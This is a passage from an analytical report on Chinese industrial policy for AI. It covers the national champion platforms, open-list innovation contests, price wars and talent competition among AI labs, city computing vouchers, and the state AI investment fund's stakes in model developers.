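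| Industry | Divided | Merged | Stated reason for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1999 | 2008 | Pool resources and end redundant projects |
| Rolling stock | 2000 | 2015 | Stop price wars abroad and win more exports |
| Shipbuilding | 1999 | 2019; listed companies in 2025 | In 2025: integrate yards, improve purchasing and regulate competition |
| Space and missiles | 1999 | Separate in 2025 | None |
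| Oil | 1998 | Separate in 2025 | None |
| Telephones | In stages to 2002 | From six carriers to three in 2008 | Make competition more even |

Harmful competition abroad and falling demand can explain only some of Beijing's decisions about whether to merge state companies. CNR and CSR did hurt each other abroad, though demand at home was growing fast. China had 285 high-speed trains in 2009 and 3,241 in 2020. Weak demand might explain the shipbuilding merger of 2019, but not the one in 2025. Neither reason explains the aviation merger, since AVIC I and AVIC II rarely competed in foreign markets and China expected to need thousands of airliners. CNPC and Sinopec stayed separate even though the oil price fell by more than half in 2014 and 2015.

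Who benefits from the competition seems to matter more. The state has less reason to stop companies from cutting prices when the customers are Chinese, because the savings stay in the country, than when it pays for two companies and part of the benefit goes to foreign buyers. This explanation fits the trainmakers and the telephone carriers well, and the shipbuilders reasonably well, because they sold many ships abroad. Aviation is still an exception, because its two groups competed so little.

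With so few cases, though, a rule that fits most of them is easy to find. The trainmakers and shipbuilders also merged during a general campaign to create fewer and larger state companies. Beijing might have merged them even if they had never competed for foreign orders. But the campaign doesn't fully explain the mergers either, because it left the oil companies and telephone carriers separate.

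## The AI firms named as national champions from 2017

The state already owned the trainmakers and shipbuilders when it divided and merged them, but private companies had built much of the artificial intelligence industry before Beijing took a close interest. The government began on 15 November 2017, when the Ministry of Science and Technology named four firms to build "open innovation platforms". It assigned autonomous driving to the search company Baidu, smart cities to the online retailer Alibaba, medical imaging to the games and messaging company Tencent, and speech to the speech recognition company iFlytek. Meng and Dai, in *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*, called them the country's first batch of national champions in AI.

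The ministry gave each national champion a different field, so the scheme did not put Baidu in competition with iFlytek. The closest parallel among the state industries is the early arrangement between the trainmakers CNR and CSR, when each had its own region.

### One firm to a field

The ministry announced the four at the launch meeting for the national AI plan. The State Council had issued the plan that July, aiming for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The science minister, Wan Gang, told the meeting that companies should have the main role in a market-oriented approach, according to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*.

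New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) pointed out that the companies had already started all four projects and that officials seemed keen to take the credit. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, argues that the national plan as a whole likewise mostly upgraded schemes that provinces and private companies had already begun. So the ministry gave official recognition to each company's existing strengths rather than dividing up the industry as the government had divided AVIC.

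SenseTime, a face- and image-recognition start-up, became the fifth champion in 2018, for computer vision. On 29 August 2019 the ministry added ten more, listed in EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI*. It assigned basic software and hardware to Huawei, smart homes to Xiaomi, supply chains to JD.com, finance to Ping An, cybersecurity to Qihoo 360, education to TAL and marketing to Mininglamp. Megvii got "image sensing", Yitu "vision computing" and Hikvision "video sensing".

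Those last three fields are hard to tell apart, and SenseTime already had "intelligent vision". All four companies sold systems that recognise people in camera footage. *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019), which China's Ministry of Science and Technology had published earlier that month, allows one platform for each field "in principle" and requires clear differences between the fields. The ministry seems to have used four names for the same field instead of choosing between four strong vision companies. This avoided a fight, but officials never had to find out which company was best.

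A company applying for a platform chose its own field and described its technology and plans. It could recommend itself or go through its provincial science department. A panel of experts then heard its presentation, and the ministry made the final choice. The rules let the ministry choose some of the experts from the people running existing platforms, so one champion could help decide whether another company became one.

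After that, the firm had to report to the ministry every year. The ministry could close a platform if the firm stopped doing its job or if the platform harmed society. The rules contain no procedure for giving the field to a competitor with a better product.

### What the title brought

The ministry expected each champion to do research in its field, help turn the results into products, open its data and software to others, and support small companies that wanted to build on them. In practice, opening software meant offering resources such as test data, ready-made models and interfaces for outside developers.

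The national champion title itself brought little money. Under the rules, the firms are the main source of funding and must commit to further investment, though they can earn some of it back by licensing their technology or charging for its use. A champion may have found it easier to get grants elsewhere. New America noted that the national planning agency could give AI companies subsidies quickly and at its own discretion.

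Access to public data and facilities was probably more valuable. *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019), from DigiChina, a project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, describes the access officials gave each of the first five firms.

| Firm | Assigned field | What officials opened to it | Early project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Autonomous driving | Space to test vehicles | Apollo, a set of open driving software with dozens of partner firms |
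| Alibaba | Smart cities | City infrastructure | City Brain, which several local governments used for traffic, energy and water |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data | Miying, which screened people in Shenzhen for diabetic eye disease |
| iFlytek | Speech | The judicial system | Project 206, a case-handling system for Shanghai's courts |
| SenseTime | Computer vision | Surveillance systems | Face recognition for police and city authorities |

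A company can't simply buy hospital scans or court records, so for some of these firms access to this data may have been worth more than a grant.

The champions also gained influence over policy. Each of the first four had a seat on the ministry's 27-member AI advisory committee in early 2018, according to New America's list of members. According to DigiChina, the champions were in effect writing many of the standards and interfaces for their fields, together with universities and officials.

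Assigning fields to the firms did little to divide the market. DigiChina found that many of the 15 firms were competing in one another's assigned fields in 2019, and thought that platforms like these would probably have appeared without any central planning.

### Protection from state-owned rivals

SenseTime executives told Gregory Allen, an American analyst who went to China four times in the second half of 2018, that the national champions had a privileged position in setting national technical standards. They also said the national champion title was meant to assure the companies that state-owned enterprises would not threaten them with competition. Allen reported these conversations in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019).

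AI founders had reason to worry that the state might claim absolute control of their industry, as it already had with seven others. Bing Xu, a co-founder of SenseTime, said in December 2018 that governments had historically dominated technologies such as rockets and nuclear power, and that his company was "very lucky" to be private.

Allen's account is first-hand, but it records one company's understanding of what officials intended. The ministry's 2019 rules contain no promise to keep state firms out. SenseTime was also presenting itself to investors in those months, and being able to tell them it was protected from state competition would have helped.

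Six months after Allen's report came out, the ministry gave the video platform to Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker whose controlling shareholder is a central state-owned enterprise. That makes a broad promise hard to believe. Hikvision was already an established competitor, so officials may have promised only not to set up a new state company in SenseTime's field. That narrower promise would fit the facts and would still have been of some value to SenseTime.

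Being named a national champion did not protect a firm from the government, which fined Alibaba in 2021. That same year the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which was most of TAL's business. The science ministry had made TAL its champion for education two years earlier.

### Up to three firms in each area

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ran its own selection in 2018. It named 17 priority areas and planned to choose up to three companies in each, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to boost its ‘national team’*. The ministry offered the winners, up to 51 in all, "great support and promotion".

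This ministry had also published targets that several companies could pursue. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the full text of the ministry's action plan for 2018 to 2020. The ministry wanted Chinese speech recognition to reach an average accuracy of 96% by 2020, and translation between Chinese and English to exceed 85%. With up to three firms working towards the same target, officials could use yardstick competition. The science ministry, by contrast, had one firm in each field and depended largely on that firm's annual report.

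The action plan covered connected vehicles, medical imaging and speech, and the science ministry had already given the platform in each of these areas to a single firm. Two ministries were therefore choosing champions for the same products on different principles. Zeng describes four central agencies fighting over who should run AI policy, and that conflict probably explains the two schemes better than any theory about how many competitors an industry needs. The science ministry was the strongest of these agencies at first, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) names it as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, a period of big ambitions and very little regulation.

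Some people close to the industry ministry wanted less duplication. An Hui, a director at one of its think tanks, warned in the South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'* against companies developing the same AI applications separately. "Innovation needs overall guidance," An said. In 2008, officials had made a very similar complaint about AVIC I and AVIC II.

### How an open-list contest works

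The Chinese title of the industry ministry's 2018 plan includes the word *jiebang*, which means taking down a posted notice to accept the task on it. It is half of *jiebang guashuai*, the term for an open-list contest. In April 2016, Xi Jinping suggested using such contests for important technologies, saying that whoever had the ability should take the job, wherever they came from. Guizhou province published a list of problems in coal technology in 2017, several other provinces followed, and the central government adopted the method nationally in 2020.

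Yang and Gong (2026), in *“揭榜挂帅”制度能否提升企业创新绩效*, divide a contest into four stages.

1. Companies report technical problems that they can't solve themselves. Officials select some of these and publish them as a list.
2. Teams apply to solve a problem on the list, without needing any particular rank or qualification. Officials choose the best proposal and announce the winner.
3. The winning team does the work, and officials check its progress at agreed milestones.
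4. The team submits its result for a final test, in which the organisation that will use the technology takes part. If the result meets the targets, the team collects its reward.

Most losing teams are presumably eliminated at the second stage, when they have spent only what it took to apply. A team that wins there can still fail at a milestone or in the final test. Some provinces are lenient about such failures. Under rules that Jilin issued in 2021, officials can excuse a team that worked diligently but chose the wrong technical route, as long as it returns any unspent money. This encourages teams to attempt difficult problems, but it also makes losing less painful.

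Under the older research grant system, officials mostly paid in advance, and applicants needed the right seniority and titles. Open-list contest organisers tie payment more closely to results. They also expect companies and private investors to provide most of the money, and use public funds mainly to attract it.

The weakness of an open-list contest with one chosen team is that officials choose from written proposals before anyone has built anything. Yang and Gong explain that when the organisation posting the task can't settle on a single partner, it can have several teams try different technical routes and eliminate the weaker ones along the way. This is called a parallel-team contest (*saima*), and the government named both methods in its 2021 five-year plan. The air force seems to have chosen the J-20 in roughly this way.

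### AI contests since 2021

The industry ministry has repeatedly used open-list contests for AI. In its 2018–2020 action plan, it wanted a data-centre chip capable of 128 trillion 16-bit calculations a second by 2020. In *2021年人工智能产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南*, the guide for its 2021 contest, it asked for a training chip with the same speed by 2023. The new task added speeds for other kinds of calculation and a limit on power use, but the ministry is unlikely to have kept the 16-bit target if enough Chinese chips had already reached it.

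By 2025 the ministry no longer set a fixed speed. *2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2025) requires a chip for training large models to reach at least 90% of the computing performance of the world's advanced training chips by 2027. This target gets harder to meet whenever Nvidia releases a better chip. The guide also sets a task for computing clusters that run large models, which must use at least 80% of their processing capacity and produce the first word of an answer within a fifth of a second.

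General-purpose AI joined the contests run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. 工业和信息化部's *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), the notice announcing that year's "future industries" contest, lists general AI as one of four subjects, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

These contests are less open than their name implies. For the 2025 round, 工业和信息化部's *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) let any company or public institution registered in China apply, alone or with up to four partners. But each application needed a sponsor, such as the applicant's provincial industry department or the central enterprise it belonged to, and most provinces could nominate no more than 50 projects. At 50 each, the 31 provincial-level governments could still nominate about 1,550. A good team without connections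 in its provincial government might not be nominated.

Provinces and cities also hold their own contests. *关于开展2025年新一代通用人工智能创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), from 上海市经济和信息化委员会, announced a Shanghai contest for general AI with five subjects, including robots and AI for scientific research. In Anhui, prospective users post the tasks and offer a sum for each. On the province's 2025 list, *2025年度安徽省人工智能场景创新项目榜单* (2025), a mining company offered 57 million yuan for an AI upgrade of an open-pit mine, and a hospital offered 5 million for a system to help diagnose stomach cancer. A hospital that has to use the system has more reason than a panel of experts to judge it strictly.

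Some of the newest tasks are close to ordinary product development. A guide from a national test centre for AI in mobile devices, *国家人工智能应用中试基地（移动终端方向）“揭榜挂帅”项目申报指南*, calls for smart glasses with at least four AI functions by the end of 2026, with at least 25 prototypes as evidence.

### Testing the contests on listed companies

Yang and Gong also tried to measure whether open-list contests make companies more innovative. They used 30,250 yearly observations from 2013 to 2023 of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Provinces started their contests in different years and for different industries, so the researchers could compare changes in patenting between companies that a contest covered and companies that it didn't.

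The measure was the logarithm of one plus the number of patents that a company received the following year and held jointly with another organisation. The contests raised it by 0.042. For a company with one joint patent a year, this is an increase to about 1.09, or one extra patent a year for every 12 such companies. The effect on invention patents, which require a bigger technical advance than other kinds, was almost the same at 0.044.

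The effect is small but statistically solid. The two groups of companies had followed similar trends before the contests began, and none of 500 random assignments of the contests to companies produced an effect as large as the real one. The study also found no change in government subsidies, which makes it less likely that the contests were simply a way of giving companies more public money.

But a company counted as covered if its province's contest included its industry, even if it had never applied. The winners may have gained much more than the average, or other policies for the same industries may have produced some of the effect. The study also counted only joint patents. Organisers of these contests encourage companies to work with partners, so some of the increase could come from companies sharing patents they would otherwise have filed alone.

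The results are least encouraging for the industries closest to AI. Yang and Gong found no significant effect in six industries where patent lawsuits are common, including software and electronics manufacturing. The estimate was −0.003 for all joint patents and 0.026 for inventions, with the latter too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They attribute this to companies' fear of leaking secrets to partners. Most of the big AI companies were also missing from the data. Of the first five champions, only iFlytek is listed on a mainland exchange, while Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and SenseTime are listed outside mainland China.

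### The first five in their own fields

Baidu has had the most visible success in its assigned field. By early 2018 it had signed up dozens of Chinese and foreign companies as partners for Apollo, and in 2022 it began charging passengers in Wuhan and Chongqing for rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. By 2019, iFlytek was supplying speech recognition for high school oral exams in ten provinces, city governments were using Alibaba's technology, and a Shenzhen hospital was using Tencent's.

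Any of this is hard to attribute to the title, since the ministry chose companies that were already ahead. A fair test would compare them with companies that applied and narrowly missed, but the ministry's rules provide only for announcing the winners.

SenseTime was growing very fast when it became a champion. According to Allen, it claimed revenue growth of 400% a year for three consecutive years and had about 600 full-time researchers. The ministry wanted champions to share their tools, but SenseTime had made little progress on this. More than two years after it announced Parrots, its software for building AI systems, none of the Chinese computer scientists Allen met outside the company had heard of it. Allen was writing only months after SenseTime got its title, so this is better evidence of where the company started than of what the title achieved.

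Being close to the government also caused the champions problems abroad. In October 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Yitu and Hikvision, a third of all the champions, because of their part in surveillance in Xinjiang. The United States objected to what the companies sold rather than to their title as champions, but surveillance was the public business that officials had opened to SenseTime. A month later, DigiChina warned that the champion scheme might hurt the companies in advanced markets.

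The ministry had assigned each of the first five champions a separate field, but in 2023 all five released large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They were now competing with one another and with newcomers to sell much the same product.

### The models that nobody assigned

The ministry's list of 15 companies did not include ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which was already a large AI user in 2017 and has since become one of China's main developers of language models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the country's best-known developers of language models, were never on the list either, but their absence is a weaker criticism of the ministry because both companies started in 2023.

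Language models like today's were not an assigned field either. Researchers at Google had described the transformer, the design these models depend on, only five months before the ministry named its first champions, and few people foresaw what it would lead to. The closest items in the official plans were iFlytek's speech platform and the industry ministry's targets for translation and voice assistants. Officials based their list of fields on the products they could see in 2017. A single model can now handle speech, pictures and translation, so several of those fields have partly merged.

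Defenders of the scheme can reply that it was never meant to find the best AI laboratory, since the first principle in the ministry's 2019 rules is that applications should drive the work, and self-driving cars and medical scans are applications. Ding (2022), in *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, gives this reply a theoretical basis by comparing AI to electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, which bring benefits only when many other industries learn to use them. A company that develops AI can't have all the data and knowledge it would need in hospitals, factories and courts, so it has to work with others. Backing two or three champions suits AI badly, though it may suit an industry like aircraft, where a firm needs to guard its secrets. Ding argues that China's AI policy departs from the usual picture of a state that props up a few national champions.

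The rules on sharing data and software support Ding's reading, as does the growth of the list from 4 firms to 15. On this reading, the scheme should be judged by whether small companies and public services made much use of what the champions opened to them. The champions' annual reports to the ministry would be a good place to look for evidence. But if the aim was to spread AI through the economy, the scheme isn't also evidence that officials are good at spotting the next leading company. Officials picked firms that had already succeeded, and the next important technology came partly from firms that didn't yet exist.

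Kam (2026), in *China's AI Start-ups as "National Champions"*, describes AI start-ups as increasingly taking on the role of national champion. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Its valuation depends on its reputation as a national champion and on investors' expectation of long-term state support. Such support would be a far bigger commitment than the one SenseTime's executives described in 2018.

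## Competition between AI labs and between the provinces that back them

By late 2026, dozens of Chinese companies were training large AI models and competing for many of the same customers. No ministry had assigned them the work, and several came from industries with little connection to AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts this large group of competitors with the United States, where mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete at the frontier.

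| Company | Owner or origin | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Grew out of a hedge fund | V4, its first with over a trillion parameters (April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up founded in 2023 | Kimi K3, about 3 trillion parameters (2026) |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai | Spun out of Tsinghua University, listed in Hong Kong | Models improved by extra training on the same base |
| MiniMax | Start-up listed in Hong Kong | M4 (December 2026) |
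| Alibaba | Listed online retailer | Qwen series, over a trillion parameters since September 2025 |
| ByteDance | Privately held owner of TikTok | Doubao for text, Seedance for video |
| Tencent | Listed games and messaging company | Hy series |
| Xiaomi | Listed maker of phones and cars | MiMo series, since 2025 |
| Meituan | Listed food delivery company | LongCat 2.0 (June 2026) |

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their count roughly measures its size. The figures here come from Chang's *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (2026) and the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026). Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan also have their own models.

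The newcomers have done surprisingly well. Within a year of Xiaomi's first MiMo release, its models handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent models from many companies. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 reached the top three there in the month it came out, although Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. The games company miHoYo is building models too. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to compete with OpenAI.

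Xiaomi and Meituan can pay for AI research out of their other businesses, but the start-ups can't. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot had combined annual revenue of about $2 billion in August 2026, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). Tencent and Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan on AI equipment and buildings in a single quarter, nearly nine times the three start-ups' annual revenue.

Gul argues that having so many labs protects China if one or two of them fail. As with two teams designing a fighter, this works only if the labs don't all fail for the same reason. Their methods differ. Moonshot has bet on very large models, Zhipu on more training after the first stage, and DeepSeek on more efficient computing. But a shortage of computing power could hold back many of them at once. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reported that when MiniMax released M4 on 6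 December, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

### A "permanent" price cut

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. David Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, writes that the cuts badly hurt mid-sized AI companies and left fewer competitors. Xiaomi, which could afford to lose money on its models, still started selling them in 2025.

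DeepSeek began another round of price cuts in May 2026 with a permanent 75% cut for its best model, V4-Pro. Xiaomi cut the price of MiMo V2.5 by 99% the same month. According to *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026), Tencent then took nearly 70% off one of its models, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series, and Alibaba offered its newest Qwen model at half price during a sales festival. ByteDance launched a smaller version of Seedance at half the standard price. Analysts at Bank of America Securities saw only "limited capability gaps" between the companies' models, which leaves price as one of the few reasons for a customer to switch.

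DeepSeek's price cut, which it had described as permanent, lasted less than three months. The table shows its prices for a million tokens of V4-Pro's output. The June prices come from Jiang (2026), *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, and the August prices from 中国证券报 (2026), *DeepSeek API服务，8月17日起调价*.

| Date | Busy hours (yuan) | Other hours (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
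| Before the May cut (implied by the 75%) | 24 | 24 |
| After the May cut | 6 | 6 |
| Surcharge announced on 29 June | 12 | 6 |
| From 17 August | 27 | 13.5 |

The busy hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m., Beijing time. Customers who buy more than about 78% of their tokens in those hours now pay more than they did before the May cut, so they gained nothing lasting from the price war.

DeepSeek said it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", which would be consistent with having too few computers to serve its customers. Investors may also have influenced the decision, because DeepSeek was raising money and preparing to list its shares, according to *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026). Its new prices were still low by foreign standards, at $3.96 per million tokens in busy hours compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

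### Hiring from rivals

The labs also compete for researchers. Lin points out that China's leading AI companies are all within a two-hour flight of one another, so researchers can change employers fairly easily. ByteDance, Tencent and others have recruited from rivals, sometimes with offers in the millions. Lin cites one report that rivals have targeted Alibaba's AI lab and another that a researcher has left DeepSeek.

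Lin counts it as involution when companies hire trained people from one another instead of training new ones. Suppose ten researchers change labs and each gets a raise of 5 million yuan a year. The industry then spends 50 million yuan more a year on the same ten researchers. Each lab also has less reason to train beginners if a competitor is likely to hire them away.

But researchers take what they know with them, so the new employer may avoid repeating an expensive experiment that failed at the old one. This is bad for the first lab but probably good for the country. It also makes the labs more alike, which weakens Gul's argument about safety in numbers. The size of these effects is hard to estimate because labs don't publish their employment contracts.

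### How a computing voucher works

Local governments compete to attract AI companies, and one of their main tools is the computing voucher. A company that wants to train a model rents processors in a data centre, and the local government pays part of the bill, usually 30% to 60%. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, began encouraging vouchers in December 2023. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou, Chengdu and the provinces of Shandong and Henan now issue them. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (Gregory and Hammond, American Affairs, 2026) compares the terms.

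| City | Share of the computing bill that the city pays |
|---|---|
| Beijing | 40% for Chinese-made computing, 30% for foreign |
| Shenzhen | 50% for established firms, up to 60% for start-ups |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60% |
| Shanghai | 80% of training fees |

A start-up that spends 1 million yuan on foreign chips would get 300,000 yuan back in Beijing and up to 600,000 in Hangzhou. The maximum amounts differ even more than the rates. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. At a 60% rate, a start-up would use up a $200,000 voucher with a bill of about $333,000, and Hangzhou's largest with a bill of about $1.8 million.

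Cities that outbid one another for start-ups can end up spending more without gaining any companies. If two cities each have ten start-ups, every start-up has a computing bill of 1 million yuan, and both cities pay 40% of the bills, each city spends 4 million yuan. If one city then raises its rate to 60% and attracts five start-ups from the other, its spending rises to 9 million yuan. Once the second city matches the offer and gets its five companies back, each city again has ten start-ups but now spends 6 million yuan. The extra money isn't lost to the country, since the start-ups have it and may use it to train better models.

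Vouchers matter much more to small companies than to the leading labs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly hoped to spend about 50 billion yuan within six months. Hangzhou's largest voucher is worth about 7.5 million yuan, or 0.015% of that amount. Gregory and Hammond put Hangzhou's whole voucher programme at 10 billion yuan over four years, enough for more than 300 vouchers of the largest size each year.

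Cities have other ways to compete. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source, and 5 million for a product that heavy industry or manufacturing can use. Other cities offer free offices, guarantee founders' loans or invest through city funds. Lin writes that local governments sometimes even back companies based in other provinces.

### Why a mayor wants an AI company

Local leaders win promotion through visible achievements, during their own term, in industries that Beijing has named as important. A mayor therefore benefits from having an AI company in their own city rather than in the next one, where it would help a competitor for promotion. If the company fails, the mayor may already have moved to another job. Copying other mayors is also safer, because a mayor who backs a failed AI company will be one of many, while one who ignored AI could be the only leader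 with nothing to show.

Budget pressures have the same effect. Ling Chen explains in *China's Economic Involution* that growth targets and pressure to reduce debt lead local governments to invest more in the industries Beijing favours. When they all do so, oversupply and low profits reduce their revenue, so they need growth even more. Provinces that want money from the national AI fund usually have to contribute some of their own, and their officials then want results that justify the spending.

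Provincial officials can also advance their careers without an AI lab in their province. Guizhou, a mountainous and historically poor province, has no leading model developer, but it has cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate. More than 50 data centres operate there, and the companies involved include Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

### The campaign against involution reaches AI

In July 2025 Xi Jinping criticised local officials for all choosing the same projects, and asked whether every province needed to build up industries such as electric vehicles, AI and computing power. The Party newspaper, People's Daily, presented this as advice to modernise prudently and avoid running up debt for short-term gains.

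A month later, the State Council gave the same officials a reason to do more. Its "AI Plus" plan called for deep integration of AI in six areas, with a target of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The five-year plan approved in March 2026 mentioned AI more than 50 times, nearly five times as often as the previous one. The two messages don't strictly conflict, because a province can put AI into its factories without paying for its own lab, but an ambitious official could easily give the second much more weight than the first.

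The government has also been trying to stop price wars across the economy. On 10 September 2026 the NDRC and the market regulator published a method for deciding whether a manufacturer is selling below cost (Yu, *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars*, 2026). Regulators calculate unit cost from audited reports and can adjust it if a factory is running far below the industry's average capacity. If they can't determine a company's cost, they can use a reduced industry average. Ten days later Shu Wei, a vice-minister at the market regulator, promised cost investigations, price inspections and rules on pricing by internet platforms, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026).

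The cost method would be difficult to apply to AI, even if regulators extended it beyond manufacturers. Suppose a model costs 600 million yuan to train and 3 yuan to run for every million tokens. If the lab sells 100 trillion tokens, training adds 6 yuan per million, so the full cost is 9 yuan and a price of 6 yuan is below cost. But if the low price doubles sales, training adds only 3 yuan, the full cost falls to 6, and the lab breaks even. A regulator would have to guess future sales to decide whether the price was illegal. Open models add another problem, because other companies can run them and sell access without having paid for the training.

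There is no sign that regulators have penalised an AI lab over its prices. The September rules commit regulators to concentrating on the industries where price-cutting is worst, but don't name any. Other industries have come under more direct pressure. Caixin reported the same week that China had paused new battery projects while it reviewed capacity.

The campaign also had little visible effect on AI. DeepSeek started a price war ten months after Xi's remarks. Its August price rise came before the new cost rules, and its stated reason for the rise had nothing to do with involution. But Xi was talking to provincial officials, not private labs, so the price war doesn't prove that the officials ignored him. A fairer test of the campaign is whether provinces reduced their AI budgets or chose different specialities after July 2025.

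Gradient Flow's *China's AI Involution* argues that these policies may treat only the symptoms, since local governments still need growth and companies still need customers. It also notes that brutal competition helped make Chinese solar and battery companies efficient. Beijing may therefore not want to end competition in AI altogether. It has less reason to intervene than when CNR and CSR were undercutting each other in Argentina, because many of the AI companies' customers are Chinese businesses that gain from low prices.

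### An unruly market or an orchestrated one

Lin and the American Affairs essay disagree about how much of this rivalry Beijing controls. Lin thinks Western governments have overestimated the importance of state plans. He says China has about 5,100 AI companies, market forces matter as much as state direction, and Beijing is struggling to bring order to many conflicting incentives. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke goes further and argues that domestic competition has been more powerful than industrial policy.

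Gregory and Hammond argue that the central government orchestrates both cooperation and competition between provinces. It sets the goals, offers money that provinces must match, writes technical standards and leaves local officials to compete over the details. They also point to the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which the NDRC launched in 2022 to send computing work from coastal cities to data centres in the west. They say Beijing is still allowing several approaches to AI, and don't claim that it has a single plan.

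The two accounts are partly about different subjects, and they disagree mainly about the provinces. Lin's evidence is strongest on companies, since nobody in Beijing appears to have told ByteDance to cut its prices by 99% or DeepSeek to raise its own again. Gregory and Hammond's is strongest on infrastructure, where the NDRC chose eight computing hubs and ten groups of data centres.

Lin is less convincing about the provinces. Citing Gregory and Hammond's essay, he writes that more than 30 provincial governments are funding rival AI champions. But the same essay describes Guizhou, which has no leading model company and concentrates on data centres. Lin also cites Anhui's AI plan, which attributes the province's investments to regional competition rather than orders from Beijing. That doesn't help to choose between the two accounts, because a province would give the same reason if Beijing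 had deliberately set the provinces to compete.

Gregory and Hammond's account of Guizhou is also inconsistent. They say that central planning forces western provinces such as Guizhou to specialise, but later say that the provinces with useful specialities received no instructions from Beijing and found their roles through their own resources and industries. If the second statement is right, geography explains much of the coordination. The dates of investment in Guizhou's data centres would help to settle this. If most of it came before 2022, the NDRC mainly recognised what the province was already doing.

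The timing and terms of cities' vouchers could provide a better test. Both accounts can explain why many cities now have vouchers, since cities might have followed the NDRC or copied one another. If most cities introduced them soon after December 2023, on similar terms, the central government was probably leading. If cities made their terms more generous each time a nearby city improved its offer, competition between cities mattered more.

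Liu (2026) shows how a researcher might check this in *Mapping the Local State*, a master's thesis at Duke University. Liu used a language model to classify 1,123 documents on electric vehicle policy from Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui. Simple measures, such as subsidies and infrastructure targets, became similar across the four provinces under central mandates. More complicated ones, especially research coordination, stayed different because some governments were better able to carry them out. This supports a version of Gregory and Hammond's view in which Beijing can standardise the easy policies but not the difficult ones. The evidence on timing is weak, though, because Liu's test of a 2020 central plan used only seven years of data. Electric vehicles also need compatible chargers across the country, which gives provinces a reason to coordinate that AI labs don't have.

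Promotions would also help show whether Beijing wants provinces to specialise. If it does, officials who built data centres in Guizhou should be promoted as often as those who attracted an AI lab to Hangzhou. If only the second group gets promoted, other provinces will keep trying to produce their own DeepSeek, even if Xi criticises duplication.

The strongest evidence of whether Beijing controls the bidding would come from an attempt to stop it. The NDRC could, for example, limit vouchers to 40% of a company's computing bill. If Hangzhou and Shenzhen then cut their rates, Gregory and Hammond would have a good case that Beijing had controlled the contest all along. If the cities kept paying 60% by calling the subsidy something else, Lin would be right about the provinces as well as the labs.

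## State shareholdings and controls across rival AI labs

The central government has bought small stakes in several of the competing labs. It invests mainly through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which two ministries set up in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan. The fund owns less than 0.5% of DeepSeek, whereas the state owned both of the aviation groups it created in 1999. The government has more power over the labs as a regulator than as a shareholder, because its rules on exports, takeovers and travel can apply to all of them at once.

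### The fund and its holdings

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance founded the AI fund, according to 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a trade article that compares three state investors. Almost all the money, 60 billion yuan, came from the third phase of the "Big Fund", the state's investor in chipmakers. The fund will last 13 years and can invest only in AI.

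On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, told a press conference that the fund had invested in a number of good projects. He didn't name them or say what they had cost. 战投观察 listed about 16 from company registers and press reports, with known payments totalling about 5.4 billion yuan. That is less than a tenth of the fund's money after 21 months.

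Four of the companies on the list develop large AI models.

| Company | Reported stake | Reported payment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28% in July 2026, 0.39% in November | About 2 billion yuan in two rounds | Company register for the stake, press for the payment |
| Kling, Kuaishou's video model business | About 1.14% | 1.4 billion yuan | 战投观察 |
| iFlytek | 0.80% | Not known | 战投观察 |
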